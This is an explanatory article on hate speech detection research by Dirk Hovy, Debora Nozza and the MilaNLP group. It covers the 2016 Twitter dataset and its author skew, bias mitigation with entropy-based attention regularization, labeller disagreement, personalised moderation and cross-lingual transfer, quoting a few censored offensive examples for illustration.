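# Dirk Hovy, Debora Nozza and MilaNLP on hate speech, offensive language and profanity in language research

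## Background: the researchers and how hate speech is detected

Hate speech detection uses computer programs to identify posts that attack people for belonging to a social group, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. It is a task in natural language processing, the field of building programs that process human language. Social media users write far more than human moderators could read, so platforms need these programs to pick out posts for closer review. Dirk Hovy and Debora Nozza study the task at Bocconi University in Milan, where both belong to the language-technology group MilaNLP. The group has trained detectors, measured their biases, tested them in several languages and surveyed how scientific papers print offensive words.

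Hate speech researchers have to work with the language they want to reduce. They collect thousands of hateful posts, ask people to read and label them, and print some of them so that readers can judge the work. In *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications*, Nozza and Hovy (2023) write that scientists have to report accurately what they do, but that repeating hate speech needlessly can harm readers and makes it more frequent on the internet.

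### The researchers

Hovy is a professor of computer science and Nozza is an assistant professor. Each has won a €1.5 million starting grant from the European Research Council. Hovy's project adds demographic factors, such as a speaker's age, to language processing. The project's web page, MilaNLP's *INTEGRATOR*, gives the example of "sick", a word that teenagers use to mean "great" and that language systems of the time could not interpret.

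Bocconi University's *We Can Help Language Technologies Understand What We Want* (2023) announced Nozza's project, whose full name is Personalized and Subjective approaches to Natural Language Processing. MilaNLP's *PERSONAE* explains the reasoning behind it. Most research assumes that every post has one correct label, whoever reads it. Nozza rejects that assumption for abusive language, though the point is disputed. She wants systems that individuals can adapt, for example to control what they see on social media.

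Nozza also helped to run the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH), a yearly meeting for research on detecting and moderating abuse. Nozza and four fellow organisers chose subjectivity and disagreement as the theme for 2023, which they introduced in *The 7th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* (2023). Hovy gave one of that year's keynote talks. Nozza also co-edited *Proceedings of the 8th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2024) and *Proceedings of the 9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2025). Before these workshops, Nozza helped to run several public contests in which teams built detectors for the same data, including HatEval, a 2019 contest on hate speech against immigrants and women in English and Spanish tweets.

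The group also measures hurtful text generated by language models, which are programs that predict words from their context. In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) had versions of two widely used models, BERT and GPT-2, complete neutral sentences such as "The woman dreams of being a ..." in six languages. The models supplied a hurtful word 4.3% of the time.

### Hate speech, offensive language and profanity

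Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to it. It doesn't need to contain a swear word, as in the invented example "Immigrants are parasites, and nobody should rent them a room." Offensive language is language that readers find rude or hurtful, whether or not it attacks a group. "Your brother is an idiot and his singing is worse" is offensive but isn't hate speech, because it insults one man and not for belonging to a group. A profanity is a vulgar or highly offensive word. It can appear in hateful text, but also in harmless text, such as a friend's congratulatory message "You passed? F*cking brilliant!"

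Real posts show the same mismatch between words and intent. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues, 2019) quotes one tweet that accuses immigrants of harming society without any direct insult, and another that uses slurs to tell a personal story. In slides for a talk, *Roadmap to universal hate speech detection*, Nozza imagines someone announcing their first conference and a friend replying "You go b*tch!!", which a program that reacts to the swear word would flag.

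Definitions of hate speech vary by country and by dataset. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, point out that free speech law in the United States protects hate speech, whereas many countries define it narrowly, as speech that targets minorities in ways that incite violence or unrest. Some datasets in their survey have only two labels, hateful and not hateful. Others have a separate label for posts that are offensive but not hateful, and HatEval also records whether a hateful tweet is aggressive and whether it targets an individual or a group. Two detectors with the same score on different datasets may therefore have learned to detect different things.

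### How a detector is built and scored

A hate speech detector is a model that labels a text as hateful or not hateful. To build one, researchers first collect posts, but abusive posts are rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would then contain between 10 and 300 abusive ones, which gives the detector very few examples to learn from. Researchers therefore often search for keywords that tend to occur in abuse, but this skews what the detector learns. Most of the resulting datasets are in English.

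People then read the posts and label them according to written guidelines. Usually more than one person labels at least part of the data, so the researchers can check how much the labellers agree.

Researchers use the labelled posts to train the model. Early detectors counted words or letter sequences and learned a weight for each. Later ones start from a language model such as BERT, which has already learned a good deal about language by predicting hidden words in large amounts of text. Researchers then fine-tune this model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. The model predicts a label for each post, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the human labels. *Countering Hateful and Offensive Speech Online* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent approach, in which researchers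 ask a large language model directly whether a post is hateful, giving it a few labelled examples or none.

Finally, the researchers score the detector on a held-out test set, which comes from the same dataset as the training data but isn't used for training. A common variant is ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

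The choice of score matters because hateful posts are usually the minority. Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. Detector A labels every post "not hateful". It is right about 900 posts, so its accuracy is 90%, but it is useless because it finds no hate speech. Detector B flags 120 posts, of which only 60 are hateful. It misses the other 40 hateful posts and correctly labels 840 posts "not hateful", so its accuracy is also 90%.

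The F1 score tells the two apart. For a given class it combines precision (of the posts that the detector put in the class, the share that belong there) with recall (of the posts that belong in the class, the share that the detector put there):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the hateful class, detector B has a precision of 60/120 = 0.5 and a recall of 60/100 = 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.55. On the harmless class, its precision is 840/880 and its recall is 840/900, which gives an F1 of 0.94. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so the small class counts as much as the large one.

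| Detector | Accuracy | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags nothing) | 90% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| B (flags 120 posts, 60 correctly) | 90% | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

A macro-F1 near 0.5 on a two-class task can thus mean that a detector has found nothing at all.

### The 2016 Twitter dataset

Hovy's work on the subject began at the University of Copenhagen, with a short paper written with a student, Zeerak Waseem, who now publishes as Zeerak Talat. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) asked which features of a tweet or its author help a program recognise racism and sexism. The paper won a 2026 Test-of-Time Paper Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The University of Edinburgh, Talat's present employer, credits it with helping to introduce the topic to natural language processing (*Informatics research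 recognised with two ACL Test of Time awards*, 2026).

To build their dataset, Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms about minorities, and noted what recurred in hateful tweets. They settled on 17 search terms, including "feminazi", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, which often prompted sexist tweets about the female contestants. Over two months they retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. The searches also returned harmless tweets with the same vocabulary, which the researchers wanted in the data. One such tweet argued that an entry ban on Muslims would solve nothing.

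They wrote 11 criteria for the labelling, partly by inverting the writer Peggy McIntosh's list of white people's privileges. A tweet counts as offensive if it uses a sexist or racial slur, or if it attacks a minority, seeks to silence it or stereotypes it negatively. It also counts if it criticises a minority without a well-founded argument or by attacking a straw man, or if it blatantly distorts the truth. Other criteria cover tweets that promote hate speech or violent crime without using it directly, defend xenophobia or sexism, or support hashtags such as #BanIslam. The last criterion covers ambiguous tweets on these topics from accounts with offensive names.

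Most of these criteria can cover hate speech that contains no slur, which a list of banned words would miss. The first, however, makes a slur sufficient on its own, so a labeller who followed it literally would mark a victim's account of being called a slur. The criteria also define "offensive" tweets, but the labels are "sexist" and "racist", which blurs the line between offensive language and hate speech.

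An outside reader, a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies, reviewed the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the disagreements, 85% concerned sexism. For instance, Waseem and Hovy had marked a complaint about "horrible #lemontarts" on the cooking show as sexist, but the reviewer had not.

Waseem and Hovy then trained a simple statistical classifier, logistic regression, under ten-fold cross-validation. It reached an F1 of 0.6458 with whole words as features and 0.7389 with character n-grams, which are sequences of up to four characters. "Sexist", for example, breaks into pieces such as "sexi" and "xist". They attribute the improvement to such pieces recurring far more often than whole words, which gives the classifier more evidence about each. Adding the author's gender raised the score only to 0.7393,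 which was not a statistically significant difference. This was a weak test of gender, since they had to guess it from names, pronouns and titles in user profiles and could do so for only about half of the users.

Many other researchers used the dataset, and in 2019 two teams reported a serious fault in it, that a few users had written most of the hateful tweets. The original paper had disclosed that only nine users wrote all the racist tweets, but not how unevenly the tweets were spread among them. Wiegand and colleagues traced 99% of the racist tweets to one account and more than 70% of the sexist ones to two. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, could still retrieve 14,949 of the tweets in late 2018, and calculated that two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. A program that labelled those two users' tweets hateful and everyone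 else's harmless would score a macro-F1 of 0.87.

Arango and colleagues tested how much this mattered with two neural detectors whose published scores on the dataset were 0.93 and 0.94. In both cases, test data had leaked into the training. Correcting this lowered macro-F1 to 0.73 and 0.80. The team then split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets, and had the detectors decide only whether a tweet was hateful. The scores fell to 0.44 and 0.35, below what detector A would get in the example above. The detectors may have learned to recognise authors, or they may have learned racism and sexism only as a handful of people wrote it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Either way, they would not help a moderator who faces new users. The finding also bears on the question in the 2016 title. Waseem and Hovy took their character sequences from users'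 profile descriptions as well as from tweets, so some of the apparent evidence about hateful symbols may have been evidence about particular people.

The dataset was also skewed by topic. Waseem and Hovy had noticed that viewers of one cooking show wrote many of the sexist tweets. Wiegand and colleagues found that "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly tied to abuse in the dataset. When they trained a classifier on this data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, it labelled 70% of them abusive, though at most 5% were. They added that they could investigate this only because Waseem and Hovy had documented their procedure carefully.

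Arango and colleagues repaired part of the damage by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from another dataset, which left them with 7,006 examples, about half the original number. They tested the same two detectors on the data from HatEval, the contest Nozza had helped to organise. The detectors' F1 scores for the hateful class rose from 0.21 and 0.22 after training on the original dataset to 0.53 and 0.62 after training on the smaller, more varied one.

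## Experiments and labelling studies on bias

The 2016 Twitter dataset showed that a detector can learn to recognize a few authors' habits instead of hate speech. Detectors can also make errors that mainly affect particular social groups. MilaNLP has studied two causes: single words that the training data associates with hate, and the labels people assign.

### Bias from single words

A detector may label "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as hate speech purely because it contains the words "Muslim" and "woman". Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* to illustrate unintended bias, in which a detector performs better or worse on texts that mention particular identity terms (words that name a social group). They trace it to lexical overfitting, in which a detector relies on single words that happened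 to be associated with one class in its training data.

Suppose 100 training tweets contain the word "Muslim" and 90 of them are hateful. A detector that labels every tweet containing the word as hateful is right about 90 of the 100, so training reinforces this shortcut. When the detector applies it to new posts, it flags harmless ones, because most people who write "Muslim" mean no harm.

Keyword searches produce ratios like this because they gather tweets about a group largely from people who abuse it. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) found that 73 of the 135 datasets they surveyed used keyword sampling. Attanasio and colleagues measured how closely the topics in each of their own three datasets matched its search keywords. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and values above 0.7 indicate high selection bias. All three datasets scored above 0.85.

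Earlier remedies needed a list of identity terms. One method added harmless sentences containing these terms to the training data, so that the terms no longer predicted hate. Nozza and two colleagues did this for misogyny in 2019, using harmless tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. In 2020, Brendan Kennedy and colleagues published another method, which penalises the detector during training if its decisions depend heavily on the listed terms.

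Neither remedy protects a group the list omits. Kennedy's list includes "Muslim", "Jewish" and "Mexican" but not "Sikh", "Asian" or "deaf", so a detector trained with it could still treat "deaf" as a sign of hate. Whoever writes the list has to foresee every group the data might mention, and do so again for each new language.

### Entropy-based Attention Regularization

Attanasio and colleagues proposed Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR), which needs no list. It discourages the detector from interpreting any word with too little attention to its context.

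BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It updates these representations in twelve layers. In each layer, a token's new representation combines information from all the tokens in the text, in proportions set by attention weights that sum to 1. If nearly all the weight for "girl" is on "girl" itself, its new representation contains little of the context, and the word alone can determine the detector's decision.

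EAR measures how widely the weights spread and rewards a wide spread:

1. Each layer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads. EAR averages them, which gives a weight a′ᵢⱼ from token i to token j.
2. A softmax function turns these averages into probabilities: aᵢⱼ = exp(a′ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a′ᵢₖ).
3. The entropy of token i is Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ. It is highest when the token attends equally to the whole text.
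4. The mean of Hᵢ over all tokens gives the layer's entropy, H.
5. The training program minimises L = L_C − α Σ H, where L_C is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the sum runs over the layers, and α sets the strength of the reward. The researchers settled on α = 0.01.

One token in a four-token text might have averaged attention weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The softmax turns these into about 0.465, 0.178, 0.178 and 0.178, which have an entropy of 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Four equal weights of 0.25 give 1.39 nats. The two values are close because the softmax flattens the weights. Without it, the uneven set would have an entropy of only 0.17. EAR therefore pushes the model only gently towards even attention. If every token in all twelve layers moved from the uneven pattern to the even one, the loss would fall by just 0.01 × 12 × 0.11, or about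 0.013, compared with the usual penalty of 0.69 for a 50:50 guess.

The same measure can help researchers find suspicious words in an ordinary detector. Attanasio and colleagues averaged each word's entropy over the training data and listed the words with the lowest values. For English misogyny, these included "girls" and "stupid", but also "shut" and "trying", which a list of identity terms would not include. They warn that such lists are incomplete and are starting points for finding faults.

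### How well EAR worked

The team fine-tuned BERT with and without EAR on separate sets of English and Italian tweets about misogyny, and on the English part of Ousidhoum's multilingual dataset. They trained each version ten times from different random starting values and averaged the results. To measure bias, they filled template sentences such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___" with identity terms. Half of each term's sentences were hateful and half were not, so the term gave no clue to the right label.

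Their main measure was subgroup AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one when both contain the same identity term. A score of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The table shows the average AUC over all terms for English misogyny, along with the weighted F1 on real tweets, which is the average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size.

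| Model | Subgroup AUC, templates (%) | Weighted F1, real tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.97 | 69.60 |
| BERT with Kennedy's list | 78.11 | 57.39 |
| The same, without "woman" and "women" on the list | 68.58 | 51.14 |
| BERT with EAR | 80.08 | 70.90 |

The list-based method reduced bias but did much worse on real tweets. Without "woman" and "women", its list had no term for the group in the test, and the method scored below untreated BERT even on the templates. EAR improved both scores.

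Subgroup AUC can fail to reveal a detector's error on "As a Muslim woman, I agree". If a detector raised the score of every sentence containing "woman" by the same amount, the hateful ones would still rank above the harmless ones, and the AUC would stay the same. The researchers therefore also compared harmless sentences that contain a term with hateful sentences that don't. On this comparison, EAR scored 75.18%, well above BERT's 66.62% but slightly below the list-based method's 76.60%.

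The evidence for EAR is weaker on the other two datasets. On the Italian templates, subgroup AUC rose only from 47.30% to 48.59%, so neither version could tell hateful sentences from harmless ones better than chance. Both versions did well on real Italian tweets, which suggests that the templates were a poor match for what the detectors had learned. There is therefore little evidence that EAR reduces bias across languages.

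On the third dataset, EAR raised subgroup AUC from 69.38% to 74.31%, but weighted F1 on the templates fell from 50.24% to 40.09%. F1 for hateful sentences rose from 39.65% to 67.45%. Since the two classes were equally large, F1 for harmless sentences must have dropped from about 61% to 13%. The detector with EAR came close to labelling every sentence hateful, which would give a weighted F1 of 33.33%. AUC can still improve because it depends only on how the detector ranks sentences, not on the threshold between the two labels. A moderator who acted on those labels would see more false alarms about identity terms, which EAR is meant to reduce.

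Template tests can show whether a detector responds to the words around an identity term in short, explicit sentences, but not how often it wrongly flags real posts by Muslim women, who may write ironically or describe abuse they have suffered. Attanasio and colleagues quote a #MeToo tweet by a rape victim that EAR labelled correctly and both BERT and the list-based method flagged, but they chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't measure how common such errors are.

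It is less clear whether large language models have the same bias. In *Personalization up to a Point* (2025), Moscato, Hu and colleagues, including Nozza, tested GPT-4o-mini on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 hand-written hateful and harmless sentences. The model found 99.6% of the hateful ones, but its macro-F1 of 0.936 implies that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. The team didn't break the results down by identity term, so it is unclear whether those terms caused the false alarms. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports a related fault in automated moderation, which fails to capture how attitudes to reclaimed slurs differ within communities. In *Beyond Hate* (2026), by contrast, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on memes labelled hateful or neutral, and both were far more likely to miss harmful memes than to flag harmless ones.

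### Separate labels for incivility and intolerance

EAR does not change the training labels. If labellers mistook harmless posts for hate, a detector that uses more context will still learn their mistakes. Non-Black labellers, for example, are more likely than Black labellers to rate African American English as toxic.

Using a single label for both rudeness and attacks on groups causes problems. *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, including Hovy, 2022) separates the two in 40,136 tweets about immigration from the United States and Britain. The labels for incivility were profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination, and those for intolerance were discrimination and hostility. A tweet could have several labels or none, and 22,007 had none. This distinction is close to the one between offensive language and hate speech, although "hostility" also includes personal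 harassment and threats to democracy.

Ten trained undergraduates labelled the tweets. When they disagreed about a tweet, they met and discussed it until they all agreed on its labels. Bianchi and colleagues preferred this to majority voting, which they thought too crude for such complex judgements. Discussion lets every labeller explain their view, but the final labels don't show why anyone changed their mind.

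The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on held-out tweets. The team also tested their models on HatEval, counting any prediction of intolerance as "hateful". The models scored a macro-F1 between 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.52 for an earlier model trained on HatEval's own data. The finer labels may have helped, but so may the 34,115 training tweets on a closely related topic, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

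Herrmann and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the labels by relabelling 2,030 memes already labelled hateful or not hateful. In their sample, 31% of memes were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant. A detector trained on tone would miss the last group, which is polite hate speech. With the original labels, the rate of missed harmful memes was 74 percentage points higher than the rate of false alarms for one model and 54 points higher for the other. Training with the finer labels narrowed these gaps to 42 and 28 points. The approach is still rare, and Wang and colleagues found that only four of 135 datasets let a post have several independent labels.

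### Labellers' own views

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, including Hovy, argue that researchers should choose between two approaches to labelling. Descriptive labelling asks annotators for their own views, which suits studies of how opinions differ. Prescriptive labelling asks them to apply one written standard, which suits platforms that must enforce a policy consistently. The team argues that datasets that follow neither approach record no clear range of opinion and no consistent rule.

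They tested the contrast on 200 tweets with 60 people, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group had to apply detailed guidelines. A control group received only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. Detailed guidelines therefore raised agreement, but a definition alone made no real difference. High agreement shows only that people applied the guidelines alike, not that the guidelines were right.

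The low agreement in the descriptive group could reflect different beliefs, but also carelessness or indecision. One way to check is to have the same people label the same items again. Gavin Abercrombie, Hovy and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran did this for hate speech in 2023 and found that people repeated their own label only 74.5% of the time on average. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, including Hovy, 2023) extended the test to four tasks, including offensive language. Sixteen people labelled 50 items per task and did so again two weeks later. On offensive language, two different people agreed on 68.3% of the items, and one person repeated their own earlier label on 74.4%.

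The small difference between these figures suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between labellers came from individuals changing their own labels. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately picked items on which earlier labellers disagreed, so the rates would probably be better on ordinary posts. They also proposed that when people disagree with each other, the item is a matter of opinion if they repeat their own labels and ambiguous if they don't. When two experts sorted the items, their judgements didn't match this scheme, and they often disagreed with each other. Repeated labelling can therefore reveal unstable labels but can't yet explain them. Few researchers use it, and in an archive of more than 80,000 papers, the team found only 56 that reported such a check.

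### Is hate speech a matter of opinion?

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that labellers' views of hate speech are not all equally valid. Amanda Cercas Curry was then at MilaNLP, and Talat had built the 2016 dataset with Hovy. In their view, offence is personal, but culture determines what is sexist or racist. Stereotypes are shared beliefs that researchers can observe and catalogue, so whether a post expresses one doesn't depend on how a reader feels about it. "Women need to be protected" may offend few people, and some may take it as a compliment, but it still presents women as weak. If researchers ask people whether they personally find it hateful, most may say no, and a detector trained on their answers will learn that it is harmless.

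Cercas Curry and colleagues also argue that people differ in their ability to recognise hate. In a 2021 study they cite, white labellers were much worse than Black labellers at identifying anti-Black racism. If a few women recognise misogyny in a post and a majority of men don't, a majority vote discards the better-informed judgement. They therefore want researchers to label hate and offence separately, recruit people with relevant experience, and let labellers indicate when they lack it.

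The best reply is that somebody still has to decide what the culture's standard is. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Written guidelines at least let others see and challenge the chosen standard, and descriptive labels show whose views it leaves out. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that a complete scheme of agreed norms may be impossible to build, and that researchers may not know which experiences qualify someone to judge a post. People who share an identity can also disagree, as their varied attitudes to reclaimed slurs show.

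Surveys of what people want platforms to remove don't settle the matter, because someone can recognise a post as racist and still want it to stay online. Cercas Curry and colleagues explicitly separate those two judgements. In one such survey, *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed people in ten countries a hateful post and found that their politics and views on free speech predicted what they wanted done about it.

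Their case is strongest on what labellers should be asked, since "Does this express a stereotype?" and "Does this offend you?" can have different answers. They offer no new experiment on who should do the labelling, so that part of their case is weaker. The prescriptive group's kappa of 0.78 doesn't resolve it, because people without the relevant experience could agree with each other and all miss the same thing. A better test would compare people with and without experience of the abuse in question. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a similar study, in which labellers rate how harmful a post is, explain their rating in at least 50 words, and say how relevant their identity or experience felt. The posts contain no slurs and look like ordinary comments on policy or culture. The researchers chose posts that people were likely to read differently depending on their background, so any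 effect will probably be larger than on hate speech in general.

### Personalised moderation

If people differ in what offends them, a platform could give each user a different filter, in line with the aims of Nozza's PERSONAE project. The danger is that a user who tolerates extreme hate would get a filter that lets it through.

Moscato and colleagues measured that danger on a dataset in which thousands of people had rated social media posts. Their personalised model processes every post in the same way but has a separate final layer for each person, trained on that person's ratings. It predicted individual ratings better than a model trained on majority votes, with a macro-F1 of 0.746 against 0.690. The team also identified 155 "extreme" raters, about 4% of the total, who disagreed with the majority on most of the posts they rated, calling them harmless when the majority called them hateful.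 When personalised to these raters, the model caught only 42% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck, compared with 87% when personalised to everyone else.

To fix this, the team had GPT-4o-mini check each post against the European Union's legal definition of hate speech. If it classified a post as illegal with enough confidence, that label overrode the personal filter. On HateCheck, this raised the extreme raters' macro-F1 by more than 30 points. On the ordinary posts, the filters' average fit to people's own ratings changed by less than 1%.

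The gain on HateCheck is less impressive than it looks because the team had already found that GPT-4o-mini did very well on it, so more overrides were bound to raise the score. HateCheck is also only a stand-in for the law. The legal definition the team quotes covers race, colour, religion, descent, and national or ethnic origin, but HateCheck also includes abuse of women, gay people and disabled people.

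The personal ratings raise a different problem, because raters scored toxicity from 0 to 4 and the team counted any score above 0 as hateful. The personal filters therefore mostly learned what people find offensive, while the legal check dealt with hate. Cercas Curry and colleagues would similarly leave offence to individual preference and judge hate by a common standard. A personal filter also needs stable preferences to learn from. The raters labelled about 24 posts each, and if they were as inconsistent as Abercrombie's labellers, some of what their filters learned was noise.

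## Experiments across languages

Most of the labelled posts used to train hate speech detectors are in English. If a detector trained on English also worked on Italian, a platform could moderate Italian without paying people to read and label thousands of hateful Italian tweets. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. It relies on multilingual language models, which learn from text in many languages and tend to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever the language. Fine-tuning such a model on English hate speech might therefore teach it to recognise hate speech in its other languages.

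### Where transfer from English fails

In *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Nozza (2021) tested the shortcut with multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. She fine-tuned it on English, Italian or Spanish tweets and tested each version on all three languages. The English and Spanish tweets came from the HatEval contest and the Italian ones from two similar contests. Unlike some earlier researchers, she kept hate against women separate from hate against immigrants. The table shows macro-F1 on the Italian and Spanish tests.

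| Training language | Women, Italian | Women, Spanish | Immigrants, Italian | Immigrants, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test | 0.808 | 0.839 | 0.777 | 0.630 |
| English | 0.449 | 0.546 | 0.590 | 0.633 |
| Spanish (for Italian) or Italian (for Spanish) | 0.337 | 0.463 | 0.683 | 0.666 |

Transfer between languages worked fairly well for hate speech against immigrants. The English-trained model even matched the Spanish-trained one on Spanish. Transfer failed for hate speech against women, most severely between Italian and Spanish, although the two languages are closely related.

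Nozza found that many of the errors involved taboo interjections, vulgar exclamations whose literal words may be insults. Italians say "porca p*ttana" (literally "pig sl*t") much as English speakers say "damn" or "what the hell". One tweet used it to ask how on earth anyone could break a washing machine. All 276 Italian tweets containing the phrase were harmless, but a transferred model with no Italian training labelled every one misogynous. The test set had 1,000 tweets, so these errors alone limited the model's accuracy to at most 72.4%. English speakers don't use equivalent words this way, so a model can't learn from English training data that the phrase is harmless, and it classifies the phrase by its literal insults.

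When Nozza then trained models on data without the interjections, the score for transfer from English to Italian rose from 0.449 to 0.662, and from Spanish to Italian from 0.337 to 0.627. Transfer from Italian to Spanish barely improved, from 0.463 to 0.479, so interjections can't be the whole explanation there. A small amount of data in the test language also helped. Adding 1% of the Italian training set (25 tweets) to the English and Spanish data raised the score on Italian from 0.440 to 0.660. The same step for Spanish raised the score from 0.603 to 0.702.

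These phrases were unusually common in the test data, partly because the organisers had collected tweets by keyword. Taboo interjections appeared in 29% of the Italian tweets about women and 78% of the Spanish ones. Misinterpreting them would cause fewer errors on a random sample of posts. The Italian-trained model may also have done well partly because it treated "porca p*ttana" as strong evidence that a tweet was harmless. This shortcut worked on the test data, but misogynistic tweets can contain the phrase too.

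Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity warn that translating posts into English first, another possible shortcut, can lose social and cultural context. For instance, a literal translation of "porca p*ttana" turns an exclamation into an insult.

### How many labels a new language needs

If 25 tweets help that much, the practical question is when to stop labelling. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, studied this for Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. The team, which included Hovy, fine-tuned models on 12 sample sizes between 10 and 2,000 posts. They drew ten random samples of each size, because a sample of 20 posts can be lucky or unlucky. Some models knew only the language in question. Others were multilingual, and the team fine-tuned some of these on 20,000 English posts first. The Italian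 results show the general pattern:

| Labelled Italian tweets | Italian-only model | Multilingual model, English first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

English data helped a lot when there were only 20 Italian tweets but gave no advantage when there were 200. The Italian-only model's score rose by 0.33 between 20 and 200 tweets, and by only 0.06 between 200 and 2,000.

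The team described this slowdown with a simple formula, where N is the number of labelled examples and F is macro-F1:

F = β₀ + β₁ ln N

The training results determine the two constants. For the Spanish-only model, β₀ was 0.288 and β₁ was 0.0792. Doubling N adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to ln N, so it raises the score by 0.0792 × 0.693 = 0.0549, or 5.49 points if a point is one hundredth of macro-F1. The formula gives the same gain for every doubling, but doubling 10 examples takes 10 new labels, while doubling 1,000 takes 1,000. For the multilingual model with the best English preparation for Spanish, a doubling added only 2.52 points, because the model started from a higher score.

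The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in the Spanish-only scores, but it overestimates the scores for large samples. It predicts a score of 0.89 at 2,000 examples, while the measured average was 0.84. The last doubling, from 1,000 to 2,000, raised the score by about one point instead of the predicted five, so the benefit of labelling more of the same data shrinks even faster than the formula implies.

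### Multilingual HateCheck

All these scores come from held-out test sets, which share the patterns of the training data. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), including Nozza and Talat, instead wrote functional tests for *Multilingual HateCheck*. Each test is a set of short cases that probes one ability. One checks whether a detector handles negation, using harmless sentences such as the French for "I don't hate black people". Another contains replies that quote hate speech to condemn it.

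The tests extend the English HateCheck to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and chose seven target groups for each language. The Hindi tests, for example, include abuse of lower-caste people. Three other native speakers checked each of the 36,582 cases.

To try the tests, the team fine-tuned a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. It scored 0.847 on held-out Spanish tweets but 0.695 on the Spanish functional tests. It correctly handled only 38% of the Italian cases that quoted hate to condemn it, and 10% of the Arabic ones. A platform that relied on this model would remove many posts by people arguing against hate.

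The data-efficiency study also used these tests, and its Arabic results show most clearly that held-out scores can mislead. A multilingual model fine-tuned on English and then on 2,000 Arabic tweets scored 0.70 on held-out Arabic tweets but only 0.26 on the functional tests, where a program that never predicts hate scores 0.23. The same kind of model had scored 0.51 on those tests after just ten Arabic tweets. More Arabic data thus improved the held-out score but made the model miss almost all the hate in the functional tests.

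The probable cause is the choice of tweets. The Arabic dataset came from a search for keywords related to hatred between Islamic sects, so the model learned little about abuse of women or other groups. Models for Hindi, whose data came from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, deteriorated in the same way. The score of 0.26 doesn't measure performance on real Arabic posts, because about 70% of the HateCheck cases are hateful, most come from templates, and all are meant to expose particular weaknesses. Nor would a good score prove that a detector is ready for use. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) has since extended this kind of test to languages of Southeast Asia.

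### Five recommendations

From these experiments, Röttger and colleagues drew five recommendations for languages with little labelled data:

1. Collect and label posts in the target language, since even a few dozen improve a detector a great deal.
2. Label a small set first, measure the result, and continue only if more labels are likely to help.
3. Collect posts in several ways, for example from different platforms and with a wider range of keywords, so that new labels add new information.
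4. Fine-tune a multilingual model on existing English data before using the target-language data.
5. Test the detector on more than one held-out set, because a single set can hide failures like the Arabic one.

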